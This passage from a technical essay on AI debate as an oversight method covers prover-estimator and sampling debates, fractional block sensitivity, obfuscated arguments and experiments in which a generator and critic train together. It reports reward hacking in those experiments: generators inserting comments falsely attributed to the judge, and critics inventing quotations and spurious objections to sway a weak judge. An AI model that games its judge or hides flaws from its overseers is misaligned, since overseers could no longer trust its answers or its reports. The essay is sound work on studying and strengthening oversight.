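However, the bound grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per split. For two subclaims, q·2^(3q) is 128, and for ten it is about 10 billion. Suppose that the earlier tree, with ten subclaims per split, four levels and 10,000 leaves, is used for a question 1,000 symbols long, and that ρ is 4. To detect a generator that lies on 1 per cent of questions, η has to be below about 1 in 100,000, and the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴. Checking every leaf would take far less computing. The formula is an upper bound, and in the ten-subclaim example the critic needed hardly any computing to find a good estimate. But the theorem guarantees savings only for arguments that become much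 longer while the number of subclaims per split stays fixed.

Nobody can carry out the construction as described, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but training would have to find it.

### Two definitions of stability

These rewards follow the proofs that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give in their appendix. The main text of their paper defines stability differently.

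In the main text, the critic estimates the subclaims one after another, and each estimate can depend on how the earlier subclaims came out in the random draw. An argument is stable if changing every estimate by less than ε, whatever the earlier outcomes, changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ·ε, with ρ below 1, so errors have to shrink as they move up the tree.

This definition doesn't account for a dishonest critic that concentrates its errors in one rare case. Suppose a claim holds if most of nine subclaims are true, and all nine are. If each of the critic's estimates is at most ten percentage points too low, the draw makes most of the subclaims false no more than about 0.09 per cent of the time, so the argument looks very stable. But a dishonest critic can give the first subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, then give the other eight a probability of 0 if the draw makes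 the first one false and 100 per cent if it makes it true. Each subclaim is still true in 90 per cent of draws, but now most of them are false in 10 per cent of draws, more than 100 times as often. The estimates of 0 are badly wrong, but they come up in only one draw in ten, so the generator rarely gets a chance to exploit them.

The definition in the appendix uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows the errors to coincide in any way. For a majority rule over nine true subclaims, ρ is 1.8, so errors of ten percentage points in the subclaims can shift the conclusion's probability by up to 18 points. For a claim that needs ten true subclaims to all hold, ρ is 10. For example, an estimate that exactly one of the ten is false, with each equally likely, is wrong by only ten points on each subclaim but gives the conclusion a probability of 0.

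Under this definition, ρ is always at least 1, because a critic can always make its errors coincide. Errors can therefore grow on the way up the tree, and the rewards have to grow by the same factor on the way down to the leaves. This ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, an existing quantity in complexity theory, and Li and colleagues later built a debate design on it.

### Where the guarantee stops

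The guarantee holds only on average across many debates. In the ten-subclaim example, the generator makes a false claim but wins 0.1 in nine debates out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so someone who saw only one debate would probably see the dishonest side win. The guarantee also allows the critic's estimates to be far off on particular questions, as long as the generator can't systematically exploit the errors. This may be acceptable in training, where a model learns from many debates, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know whether a particular report is right.

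The critic also has to be built for a specific generator. The proof fixes the generator's strategy first and then constructs a critic against it, a setup known as a Stackelberg game with the generator as leader. A critic that does well against one generator may therefore do badly against the next version. Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker guarantee than one in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Their own design provides the stronger guarantee for each question separately, but only for the same class of stable arguments.

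A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the generator knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both sides can use the same learned heuristics, as two copies of one model can. If the generator is a stronger or very different model, he expected it to find arguments the critic cannot defend against. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, the generator in this case can pick out the subclaims on which the critic's estimates are wrong.

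The rules can also defeat an honest generator whose argument is fragile. Suppose a claim is true, and the generator splits it into ten subclaims, then splits each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels. All the subclaims must be true, and the debate's rewards assume that ρ is 4. A dishonest critic gives the claim a probability of 0, the first subclaims 0.9, the next ones 0.99, and so on. These estimates are consistent at every level, so the generator earns nothing until the end. The critic gives the final leaf a probability of 0.999999, so when the judge rules that it is true, the generator earns only one millionth. With an honest critic, it would have earned 1/4⁷, about 61 times as much. An honest critic would use the same estimates against an obfuscated argument, so the rules treat both cases the same way.

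A generator can sometimes make a fragile argument more stable by supporting each leaf with several pieces of independent evidence and taking a majority vote. But the debate does not check whether the pieces are independent. If they all contain the same mistake, the vote can be wrong, and then even the safety guarantee fails.

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her but should not much change people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. In her view, the protocol does not solve the 2020 examples because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She added that a judge could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, whereas the problem she had posed was how to recognise the honest ones.

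Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked why she thought so little had changed. He suggested that if obfuscated arguments now threatened only completeness, this would be significant news to most people who knew about the problem.

Barnes hoped for rules that would reveal whether the debaters would easily find the flawed part of an argument if there was one. In the dispute over RSA-2048, for example, mathematical concepts let the debaters quickly check each lemma in the proof behind the primality test, but they have nothing comparable for checking the intervals. Rules that revealed this difference would let a judge trust some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

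## Which arguments can be checked by sampling a few of their parts?

An honest generator can win a prover-estimator debate only if its argument has a low ρ, meaning that a few wrong subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues build a simpler debate on the same condition. If ρ is low, a false conclusion has to rest on many false subclaims, so a critic that picks subclaims at random will soon find one. They also prove that if ρ is high, a checker that can learn about the subclaims only by consulting the judge must ask a great many questions, however it chooses them.

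### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Suppose an AI system's report on its social science research project states that a certain statistical assumption is justified. People would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it were sound and supported it, so the system splits its claim into 99 subclaims, one for each paper.

The generator labels 66 of the subclaims true. If its conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random, without judging any of the papers, has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26 per cent) of picking a wrong one.

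If the generator instead lists exactly 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, a single wrong answer overturns the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random may have only a 2 per cent chance of finding the error, and a critic has to check all 50 to be certain.

Finally, suppose the claim holds only if all 99 subclaims are true (a logical AND), as with a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One false subclaim is again enough to make the claim false, and if only one is false, a random pick has a 1 in 99 chance of finding it.

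The sensitivity ρ is one divided by the critic's guaranteed chance. It is 66/17 (about 3.9) when 66 papers support the claim, 50 when 50 papers do, and 99 for the contract.

### How to calculate ρ

A set of subclaims is an overturning set if reversing the generator's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. When 66 papers support the claim, any 17 of them form an overturning set. The quantity ρ, formally called fractional block sensitivity, measures how thinly a dishonest generator can spread its wrong answers and still reach a false conclusion.

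The exact definition is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. Give every overturning set B a weight w_B, and make the total as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims:

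ρ = min Σ t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each overturning set, the weights of the subclaims in it add up to at least 1.

Both programs can be solved by hand for the 66 papers. For the first, the 66 are arranged in a circle, and each of the 66 runs of 17 consecutive papers gets a weight of 1/17. Each paper lies in 17 runs, whose weights add up to 1, and the total weight is 66/17. For the dual, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers get zero. Every overturning set contains at least 17 of the 66, so it weighs at least 1, and the total is also 66/17. The total in the first program can never exceed the total in the dual, so both solutions are optimal because their totals are equal.

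The dual weights also determine how often the critic should sample each subclaim. All 66 papers in the example have the same weight, but weights can differ. Suppose that a drug works if one large trial was valid and most of nine smaller studies agree, and that the generator says all ten subclaims are true. The dual gives the large trial a weight of 1 and each smaller study 1/5, so ρ is 2.8. The critic should then pick the large trial 36 per cent of the time and each smaller study 7 per cent. Each sample has a 36 per cent chance of landing on a lie whether the generator lies about the large trial or about five of the smaller studies, so the generator gains nothing by choosing where to lie.

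The value of ρ also depends on which answer the generator defends. A generator that defends a 99-step proof has a ρ of 99. A generator that argues the same proof is wrong by identifying one step as false has a ρ of 1, because its conclusion depends only on that step.

Computer scientists defined these quantities to study how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits Tal (2013) and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016) with fractional block sensitivity, and Aaronson (2008) with a closely related measure based on randomised checking. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) sets it beside three older measures. For the 66 papers, they come out as follows:

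- Sensitivity counts the single answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. It is 0.
- Block sensitivity is the largest number of overturning sets that don't overlap. It is 3, since three sets of 17 use up 51 of the 66 papers and leave too few for a fourth.
- Certificate complexity is the number of subclaims one has to verify to be certain of the conclusion. It is 50.

A critic would therefore have to check 50 papers to be certain of exposing a false conclusion, but checking just one gives it a 26 per cent chance.

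### The debate, round by round

Li and colleagues apply this sampling at every level of a decomposition tree. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for ρ, the number of levels, and a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. With a limit of 4 and three levels, the debate goes as follows:

1. The generator answers the question.
2. The generator splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. It loses at once if the agreed rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer it is defending.
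3. The critic calculates ρ for the generator's answers. If ρ is above 4, the generator loses at once.
4. The critic draws one subclaim at random, using the dual weights as odds. The generator now has to defend its answer to that subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After three rounds, the judge rules on the subclaim that is left. The generator wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

An honest generator that knows the right answers and stays within the limit wins whatever the critic does. So the critic can go straight to a weak subclaim it has spotted instead of choosing one according to the odds.

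A dishonest generator loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Suppose it is defending a wrong answer at some level. Correcting all its wrong answers to the subclaims would reverse its conclusion, so the wrongly answered subclaims form an overturning set. In the dual, every overturning set weighs at least 1, while all the subclaims together weigh at most ρ. The critic therefore draws a wrongly answered subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. The generator then has to defend that wrong answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the probability that it has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ^d, and in either case the judge rules against it.

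This reasoning holds even if the generator chooses where to put the false subclaims, as long as it commits to its answers before the critic draws a sample. The critic has to understand how the subclaims combine without judging whether any of them is true, whereas in the 2018 debates it had to work out which subclaim was false.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the critic has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. The chance of missing it in n debates is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent after about 190 debates. An honest generator never loses, so one loss in those debates is enough to reject the answer. The judge answers at most 190 questions about a tree with 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

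The table gives the exact values for three levels when every split looks the same.

| Rule and claimed answers | Wrong answers needed to overturn a split | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 true | 50 | 1.98 | 7.8 | 22 |
| Majority, 66 true | 17 | 3.88 | 58.5 | 174 |
| Majority, 50 true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| AND, all 99 true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

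For the 66-paper majority, the conclusion can be false only if at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves are false, whereas for the AND one false leaf is enough. In the bottom two rows, checking every relevant leaf once would take less work than sampling at random.

With a limit of 4, the generator must claim that at least 66 of the 99 subclaims are true, because claiming 65 would give a ρ of 65/16, or about 4.06. An honest generator with 60 supporting papers would lose at step 3, even though its conclusion is right.

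The number of debates still grows quickly with depth. At ten levels, a ρ of 4 gives about one chance in a million per debate, so the critic would need about three million debates. If all the subclaims at every split are true, the majority rule has a ρ of 1.98, and about 2,800 debates are enough. Levels can also have different values of ρ, in which case the proof uses their product. One AND over 99 subclaims, followed by two levels of 66-paper majorities, gives about one chance in 1,500, or roughly 4,500 debates.

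### What the rules take for granted

The agreed rule has to suit the claim. If there are 500 papers and the generator lists the 99 most favourable, it can answer every subclaim honestly and still defend a false conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that a human can easily verify whether a split is valid, and that the generator loses if it proposes an invalid one. For a literature review, someone would have to check how the generator chose the papers, and sampling the chosen papers doesn't help with that.

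The critic must also be able to calculate ρ. In full, the dual has one condition for every overturning set, so ten subclaims could give about a thousand conditions and 99 could give around 10²⁹. For a majority vote, the symmetry between subclaims reduces the calculation to a division. A more irregular rule over 99 subclaims might have no such shortcut.

In the theory, the judge's answers are fixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. A real judge sometimes makes mistakes. If one answer in 100 is wrong at random, an honest generator has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 190 debates.

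*How to Avoid Debate* proposes rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people judge each leaf and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 leaves. The honest generator's risk over 190 debates then falls to about 0.2 per cent, but this requires 950 answers.

Asking more people protects against careless readers, but it doesn't make a hidden flaw easier for a critic to find. Suppose that five people judge each of the contract's 99 passages. If one passage is bad, three of the 495 answers can still decide the outcome, and the AND over the passages still has a ρ of 99.

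Li and colleagues consider a limit on ρ natural when the evidence is uncertain. They argue that one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence when each rests on fuzzy human judgement. This is persuasive for a literature review but less so for a contract or a large program, where one bad clause or line may matter and no amount of supporting evidence elsewhere makes up for it.

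### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer critic couldn't succeed with far fewer questions. They combine the judge and an honest critic into a single checker, which sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with the generator, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks m questions, there is a second set of human judgements that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

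The proof starts with the checker examining a true claim. The probabilities that it asks about each leaf add up to at most m. The weights in the first linear program spread the overturning sets thinly over the leaves, so for at least one of those sets, the probabilities add up to at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the judge's answers on that set makes the claim false, but the checker gets the same answers as before unless it asks about a leaf in the set. For the AND with 970,299 leaves, if the checker asks 1,000 questions, at least one leaf has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being asked about, and the flaw could be in that leaf.

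A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. One that never rejects a true claim and catches 95 per cent of false ones needs at least 0.95ρ^d. For three levels of 66-paper majorities, this is 56 questions, about a third of the 174 that the sampling debate uses. For the AND, it is about 922,000 of the 970,299 leaves.

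The bound counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers at most one question, but the critic predicts a person's answer at every step, and each prediction counts as a question here. So a well-trained critic can take over nearly all of the judge's work, but their combined number of questions can't fall below the bound.

The theorem also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 subclaims of an AND are the same claim, a single answer settles them. Real arguments often reuse facts. If 10,000 leaves contain only 200 distinct facts, 200 questions are enough, even if ρ^d is far larger.

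The tree is also fixed in advance. The theorem of Li and colleagues covers a checker that has to find the truth of one given tree from its leaves. In their introduction, they claim more broadly that if even the best decomposition of a question has sensitivity ρ at every step, every method needs about ρ^d consultations on that question. The proof can reverse the judgement on any leaf without affecting the others, but facts in a real subject are connected. For example, "No number from 2 to 9 divides 91" is an AND of eight subclaims, and Fermat's test refutes it without examining any of them. The theorem doesn't cover a critic with that kind of knowledge, even though the critic still can't say which subclaim is false.

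### Ways round the bound

Li and colleagues suggest two directions for future work. One is to use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the generator, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what the generator can compute, but they offer no protocol for doing so. The planted questions in the 2024 post on obfuscated arguments were an attempt of this kind, meant to expose a generator that claimed to know things it didn't.

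The other option is to stop treating the judge as a black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the question as a polynomial, a formula made of sums and products, and has the checker evaluate it at random numbers. Those numbers usually don't correspond to any yes-or-no question, so a human judge would have nothing to answer. Li and colleagues think it implausible to adapt this method to people, because it would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement, but they leave open that a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption might help.

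Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who introduced the randomised measure related to ρ, points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that such theorems first require a mathematical statement of whatever one wants to verify. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically, and he suggests that this might be 90 per cent of the problem.

*How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, the checker has to consult it only once, however fragile the computation. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions that the computation asks and the other encoding the answers. The checker picks a random point and consults the source there to test whether the two match. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so this test will almost certainly catch a wrong answer anywhere in the list.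 Any database can be rewritten as a low-degree polynomial, so the method could verify a computation that looks things up in a copy of the web. It could also be a first step towards handling sources of answers that a simple machine-learning model can imitate. But nothing suggests that a person's judgement of a contract has the form of a low-degree polynomial.

For robust computations, the same work replaces the critic with cryptography. The prover fixes its list of answers with a hash tree, a kind of fingerprint that prevents later changes. It proves that the list leads to the claimed conclusion, and the checker then tests a few random entries. This takes only one model, but that model must first carry out the whole computation, and its steps must be fixed at the start. In the sampling debate, the generator splits only the subclaims that the critic picks. The critic is also more likely to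 find a wrong answer if it samples only the papers said to support the claim. Its chance is then at least 17 in 66, compared with 17 in 99 if it samples evenly from all 99 papers. Over three levels, its chance is at least one in 58.5, compared with one in 197.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dealing separately with claims that require precision. They call it an optimistic hope that every relevant problem either depends precisely on its parts, as a mathematical proof does, or rests on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then write their mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer checks, and leave the rest to a debate that requires stability. Contracts and much ordinary software fit neither group well, because each part can matter and people have to judge many of the parts.

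### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

Chen, Li and Xun found that a faulty definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem of an early version of the prover-estimator debate paper. They replaced the definition with one equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, so prover-estimator debate and the sampling debate work for the same class of arguments.

The sampling debate gives a worst-case guarantee for arguments that can be checked by sampling a few of their parts, so someone who doubts a single report can run the debate on it 190 times and draw a conclusion about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis, like the one behind prover-estimator debate, was necessary.

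In the sampling debate, honest play is also the best choice whatever the other side does (a dominant strategy), so the critic can follow the same instructions against every generator. The critic in prover-estimator debate has to adapt to its generator, which makes training harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each generator update so it can catch up.

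The sampling debate also requires less of both models. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on the critic's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For 99 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 10⁸⁹. The sampling critic only has to count how many papers the generator says are in favour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that an honest generator in prover-estimator debate must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. In the sampling debate, the critic makes that choice, and the generator only needs to know the right answers to its own subclaims.

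A single debate gives only a weak signal in either design. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a dishonest generator may win 63 out of 64 sampling debates, while an honest one wins them all. If training ran one debate per question, lying would reduce the generator's expected reward by as little as 1.6 per cent. The gap is similarly small in prover-estimator debate, where the training signal also takes on the order of ρ^d debates to appear.

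## Does training the critic alongside the generator close the gap?

Prover-estimator debate and the sampling debate deal with obfuscated arguments by restricting what the generator may argue. Joint training improves the critic instead, without restricting the generator. The two models train together, each against the other's latest version. If the generator learns to exploit a weakness in the critic, the critic trains on the arguments that got past it until the weakness disappears, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that after enough rounds only sound arguments get through.

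That would follow if more training could remove every weakness. Whether it can depends on why the critic missed the flaw.

### Missing skill, missing budget, and flaws nobody can find

In kind (a), the critic lacks a skill. Suppose that 5 per cent of a generator's code changes rely on the wrong version of a library, and that the critic compares versions in only one review in 100. It then catches such a fault about once in 2,000 debates. The judge can confirm each catch by looking up a version number, so the critic earns a reward and compares versions more often. Once it does so in one review in ten, it catches a fault about every 200 debates and learns faster. This learning can start as long as the critic occasionally makes the right check.

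In kind (b) the critic lacks budget, and training helps up to a point. In the earlier example, the critic checks 100 of 10,000 steps at random and finds a single error 1 per cent of the time. Training might teach it that nine errors in ten occur in a recognisable group of 1,000 steps, such as those that convert units. Checking 100 steps from that group raises its chance to 9 per cent, but to reach 90 per cent it has to check all 1,000, ten times as many. The generator can respond with a longer argument, but if it has to write every step, doubling the length roughly doubles the work for both sides. A trainer who keeps increasing the critic's budget can therefore keep it level with the generator.

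No critic of comparable power can find flaws of kind (c), and the generator can make them much harder to find with little extra work. Testing a number by trial division takes ten times as much work when the number is two digits longer, but the generator only has to write those two digits. Faster factoring methods reduce this increase, but with every known method for ordinary computers, the work still grows much faster than the length of the number.

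Retraining doesn't help, because the critic rarely succeeds and its few successes don't teach it how to find flaws in other arguments. In the formal-logic recipe with 1,024 leaves, a critic that guesses reaches the false leaf about once in 1,024 debates. It is then rewarded for naming one particular statement, which was false for reasons neither model could work out. The next argument uses different statements, so the critic can't reuse that answer.

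The critic can still learn to distrust long arguments in general. If the judge sometimes accepts the complaint that a long argument must be wrong somewhere, training will teach the critic to make that complaint. Suppose the judge upholds it half the time. Sound and obfuscated arguments of the same length look alike, so the generator wins half the time with either. If a short, vague answer wins 60 per cent of the time, the generator does best to stop writing long arguments, which makes its answers shorter but no more honest. Prover-estimator debate lets the critic express its distrust as probabilities, but some sound arguments still lose there because they look like obfuscated ones.

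### Why the generator needs no intention to deceive

Training reinforces whichever arguments the critic passes. Suppose a generator produces 100 arguments, of which 70 are sound, 20 contain flaws that the critic can find, and 10 contain flaws that it can't. If the critic catches 18 of the 20 with findable flaws and none of the 10 others, 82 arguments pass, of which 70 are sound, 2 have findable flaws and 10 have unfindable ones.

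Now suppose the trainer makes the generator imitate the arguments that passed, and repeats the process once. Sound arguments make up about 87 per cent of what passes the second time, so the generator looks much better than at the start. But the critic can't find the flaws in 98 per cent of the wrong arguments, up from a third at first. A better critic would only make this happen sooner.

This generator does not obfuscate deliberately, and it may be unable to tell its sound arguments from its obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the 2020 physics debates and infer that training is likely to lead to it in some settings. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the 2020 debaters were people looking for ways to win, not models being trained.

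### How rarely the critic earns a reward

With ten subclaims per split (q) and four levels (d), a guessing critic catches a single false leaf about once in 10,000 debates (q^d). Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this too rare for efficient training. If the argument is stable and ρ is 4, the critic catches a lie about once in 256 debates (ρ^d).

The difference is larger if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge misjudges one leaf in 100 at random. An honest generator then loses 1 per cent of its debates. A generator that hides one false leaf among 10,000 loses 1.01 per cent, and one caught in one debate out of 256 loses about 1.4 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from the honest generator, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 16 million debates with each generator in the first case and about 13,000 in the second. Training doesn't involve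 a significance test, but it has to detect the same small difference in the same noise. Once the judge's errors outnumber the real catches, the number of debates needed grows roughly with the square of q^d or ρ^d.

### What kind of equilibrium training has to reach

Theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, but training reaches it only if many small updates happen to lead there, and they may not.

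Suppose a generator can leave a fault in either of two modules and the critic has time to review only one. While the critic reviews module 1, training moves the faults to module 2. Retraining then moves the critic to module 2, and the faults return to module 1. At equilibrium, the critic picks a module at random and catches half the faults, whichever module they are in. Two models that each train against the other's latest version may cycle around this equilibrium without converging to it.

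In prover-estimator debate, the critic has to play its best reply to the current generator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend extra critic updates to keep it close to that reply.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a trainer can then tell from the generator's average reward whether training has worked. In the example with a ρ of 4 and two levels, an average close to the honest reward of 1/64 is good evidence of correct answers, provided the critic is near its best reply. A dishonest generator would earn as much against a badly trained critic, and the average reward doesn't distinguish the two cases.

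In the sampling debate, the critic calculates its review probabilities instead of learning them. It would review each of the two modules half the time from the start, so the generator would gain nothing by moving its faults between them. Li and colleagues state that training towards this kind of equilibrium, in which honest play is best whatever the opponent does, is much more stable and tractable in practice, but they report no experiment testing this.

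### An experiment with mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports what happens when a generator and critic train together. It studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. The main weakness of RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model in training gets more reward by exploiting the judge's errors than by doing better work.

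They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. Each debate went as follows:

1. The generator wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, which was the same model with a different prompt, wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

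Kenton and colleagues used the problems' known answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they also trained one generator without a critic and another whose reward came directly from the known answers.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

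When a critic was trained alongside the generator, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems it hadn't trained on, the generator peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when trained with known answers. The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two baselines. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, because a trainer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

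They also tested each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The generator improved during roughly the first 40 per cent of training and the critic during the first 25 per cent, and each then levelled off. They saw no clear cycling like that in the two-module example.

### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, training also made the critiques much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it. Limits of 50 to 150 words worked, but a critic with 100 words can't explain a subtle error in much detail.

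One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later, even with the limits, it almost always objected, either to steps the generator really had skipped or to trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The instruction made no difference in the end because the critic earns nothing for persuading the judge that a solution is right. This reward rule led the critic to object so often, and would have done so even if every flaw had been easy to find.

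When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Adding a round in which the generator could answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but the critic kept making false claims.

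A separate test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward was based on the known answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore know that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade a weak judge, even without an obfuscated argument.

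Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy rose too, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton's team points out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning to weaken it.

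The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs to be trained at all. In Kenton's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that joint training is essential. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests otherwise. Instead of training the models, the experiment took several attempts from each debater and kept the one that did best with the judge. Selecting the generator's attempts raised its win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic round removed this effect, but selecting the critic's attempts as well brought no statistically significant gain. This may be because picking the best of a few attempts puts far less pressure on the judge than a long training run does, so a fixed critic is enough. Tests of fixed critics without any training also give mixed results. For example, *Debate Helps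 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate reliably helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

### Training on proofs

Proofs are a harder test because they have no final answer to look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs and to criticise them. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

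This left a loophole, because a critic could give a flawed proof the right score of 0.5 while inventing the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to check whether the faults the first critic reported were real, and multiplied the first critic's reward by the second's rating. The average rating of the first critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

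The generator trained against this critic. As the generator's proofs improved, the critic needed new examples, many of which the trainers produced automatically. They ran the critic several times on each new proof and had the second critic check any faults it reported. The proof received the low score if enough reports of a fault held up, and a 1 if none did. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion.

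The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded its proofs, so these results don't depend on the trained critic's scores.

Earlier work had paired a model that writes solutions with one that checks them. Anil and colleagues proposed these "prover-verifier games" in 2021 as a way to learn to give checkable answers, and Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the games make a language model's output easier to follow. Clearer writing helps a checker that would otherwise overlook a bad step, but it helps much less when the checker can follow every line and has too many lines to check.

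### Could these experiments have revealed an unfindable flaw?

Training the critic alongside the generator probably doesn't close the gap. In Kenton's experiment the judge ruled on the final answer, so a critic that suspected an error could solve the problem again and report a different result without finding the faulty step. The judge could check that result, since it solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. Kenton and colleagues note that flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so a judge who has seen a real flaw may have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict on the answer.

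The proofs in Shao's experiment were short enough for a mathematician to read in full, and proofs that left out details lost marks. Both conditions make it hard to hide a flaw where no reader could find it, but they also limit the method to arguments that someone can write out completely.

If an obfuscated argument had appeared, however, the automatic labels would have marked it as correct. Suppose each run of the critic has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The chance that 64 runs all miss it is about 4 per cent. If each run has only a 0.1 per cent chance, all 64 miss it 94 per cent of the time, and the proof receives a 1. The critic then trains on that label and loses reward if it gives the proof a low score. Repeated checking can catch flaws of kind (b) with enough runs, but it would train the critic to approve proofs with flaws of kind (c).

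The 2026 post on best-of-N selection raises the related concern that, on questions whose answers are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Experiments that measure success with known answers or expert graders can't easily test this, because neither is available in the cases that matter.

### Learning how the judge rules

Theorems about debate usually assume that both debaters know how the judge would rule on any exchange, but in training they have to infer this from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In each round, a question arrives, the generator proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer, and they know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one.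 Lechner and colleagues count how often the generator proposes a wrong answer.

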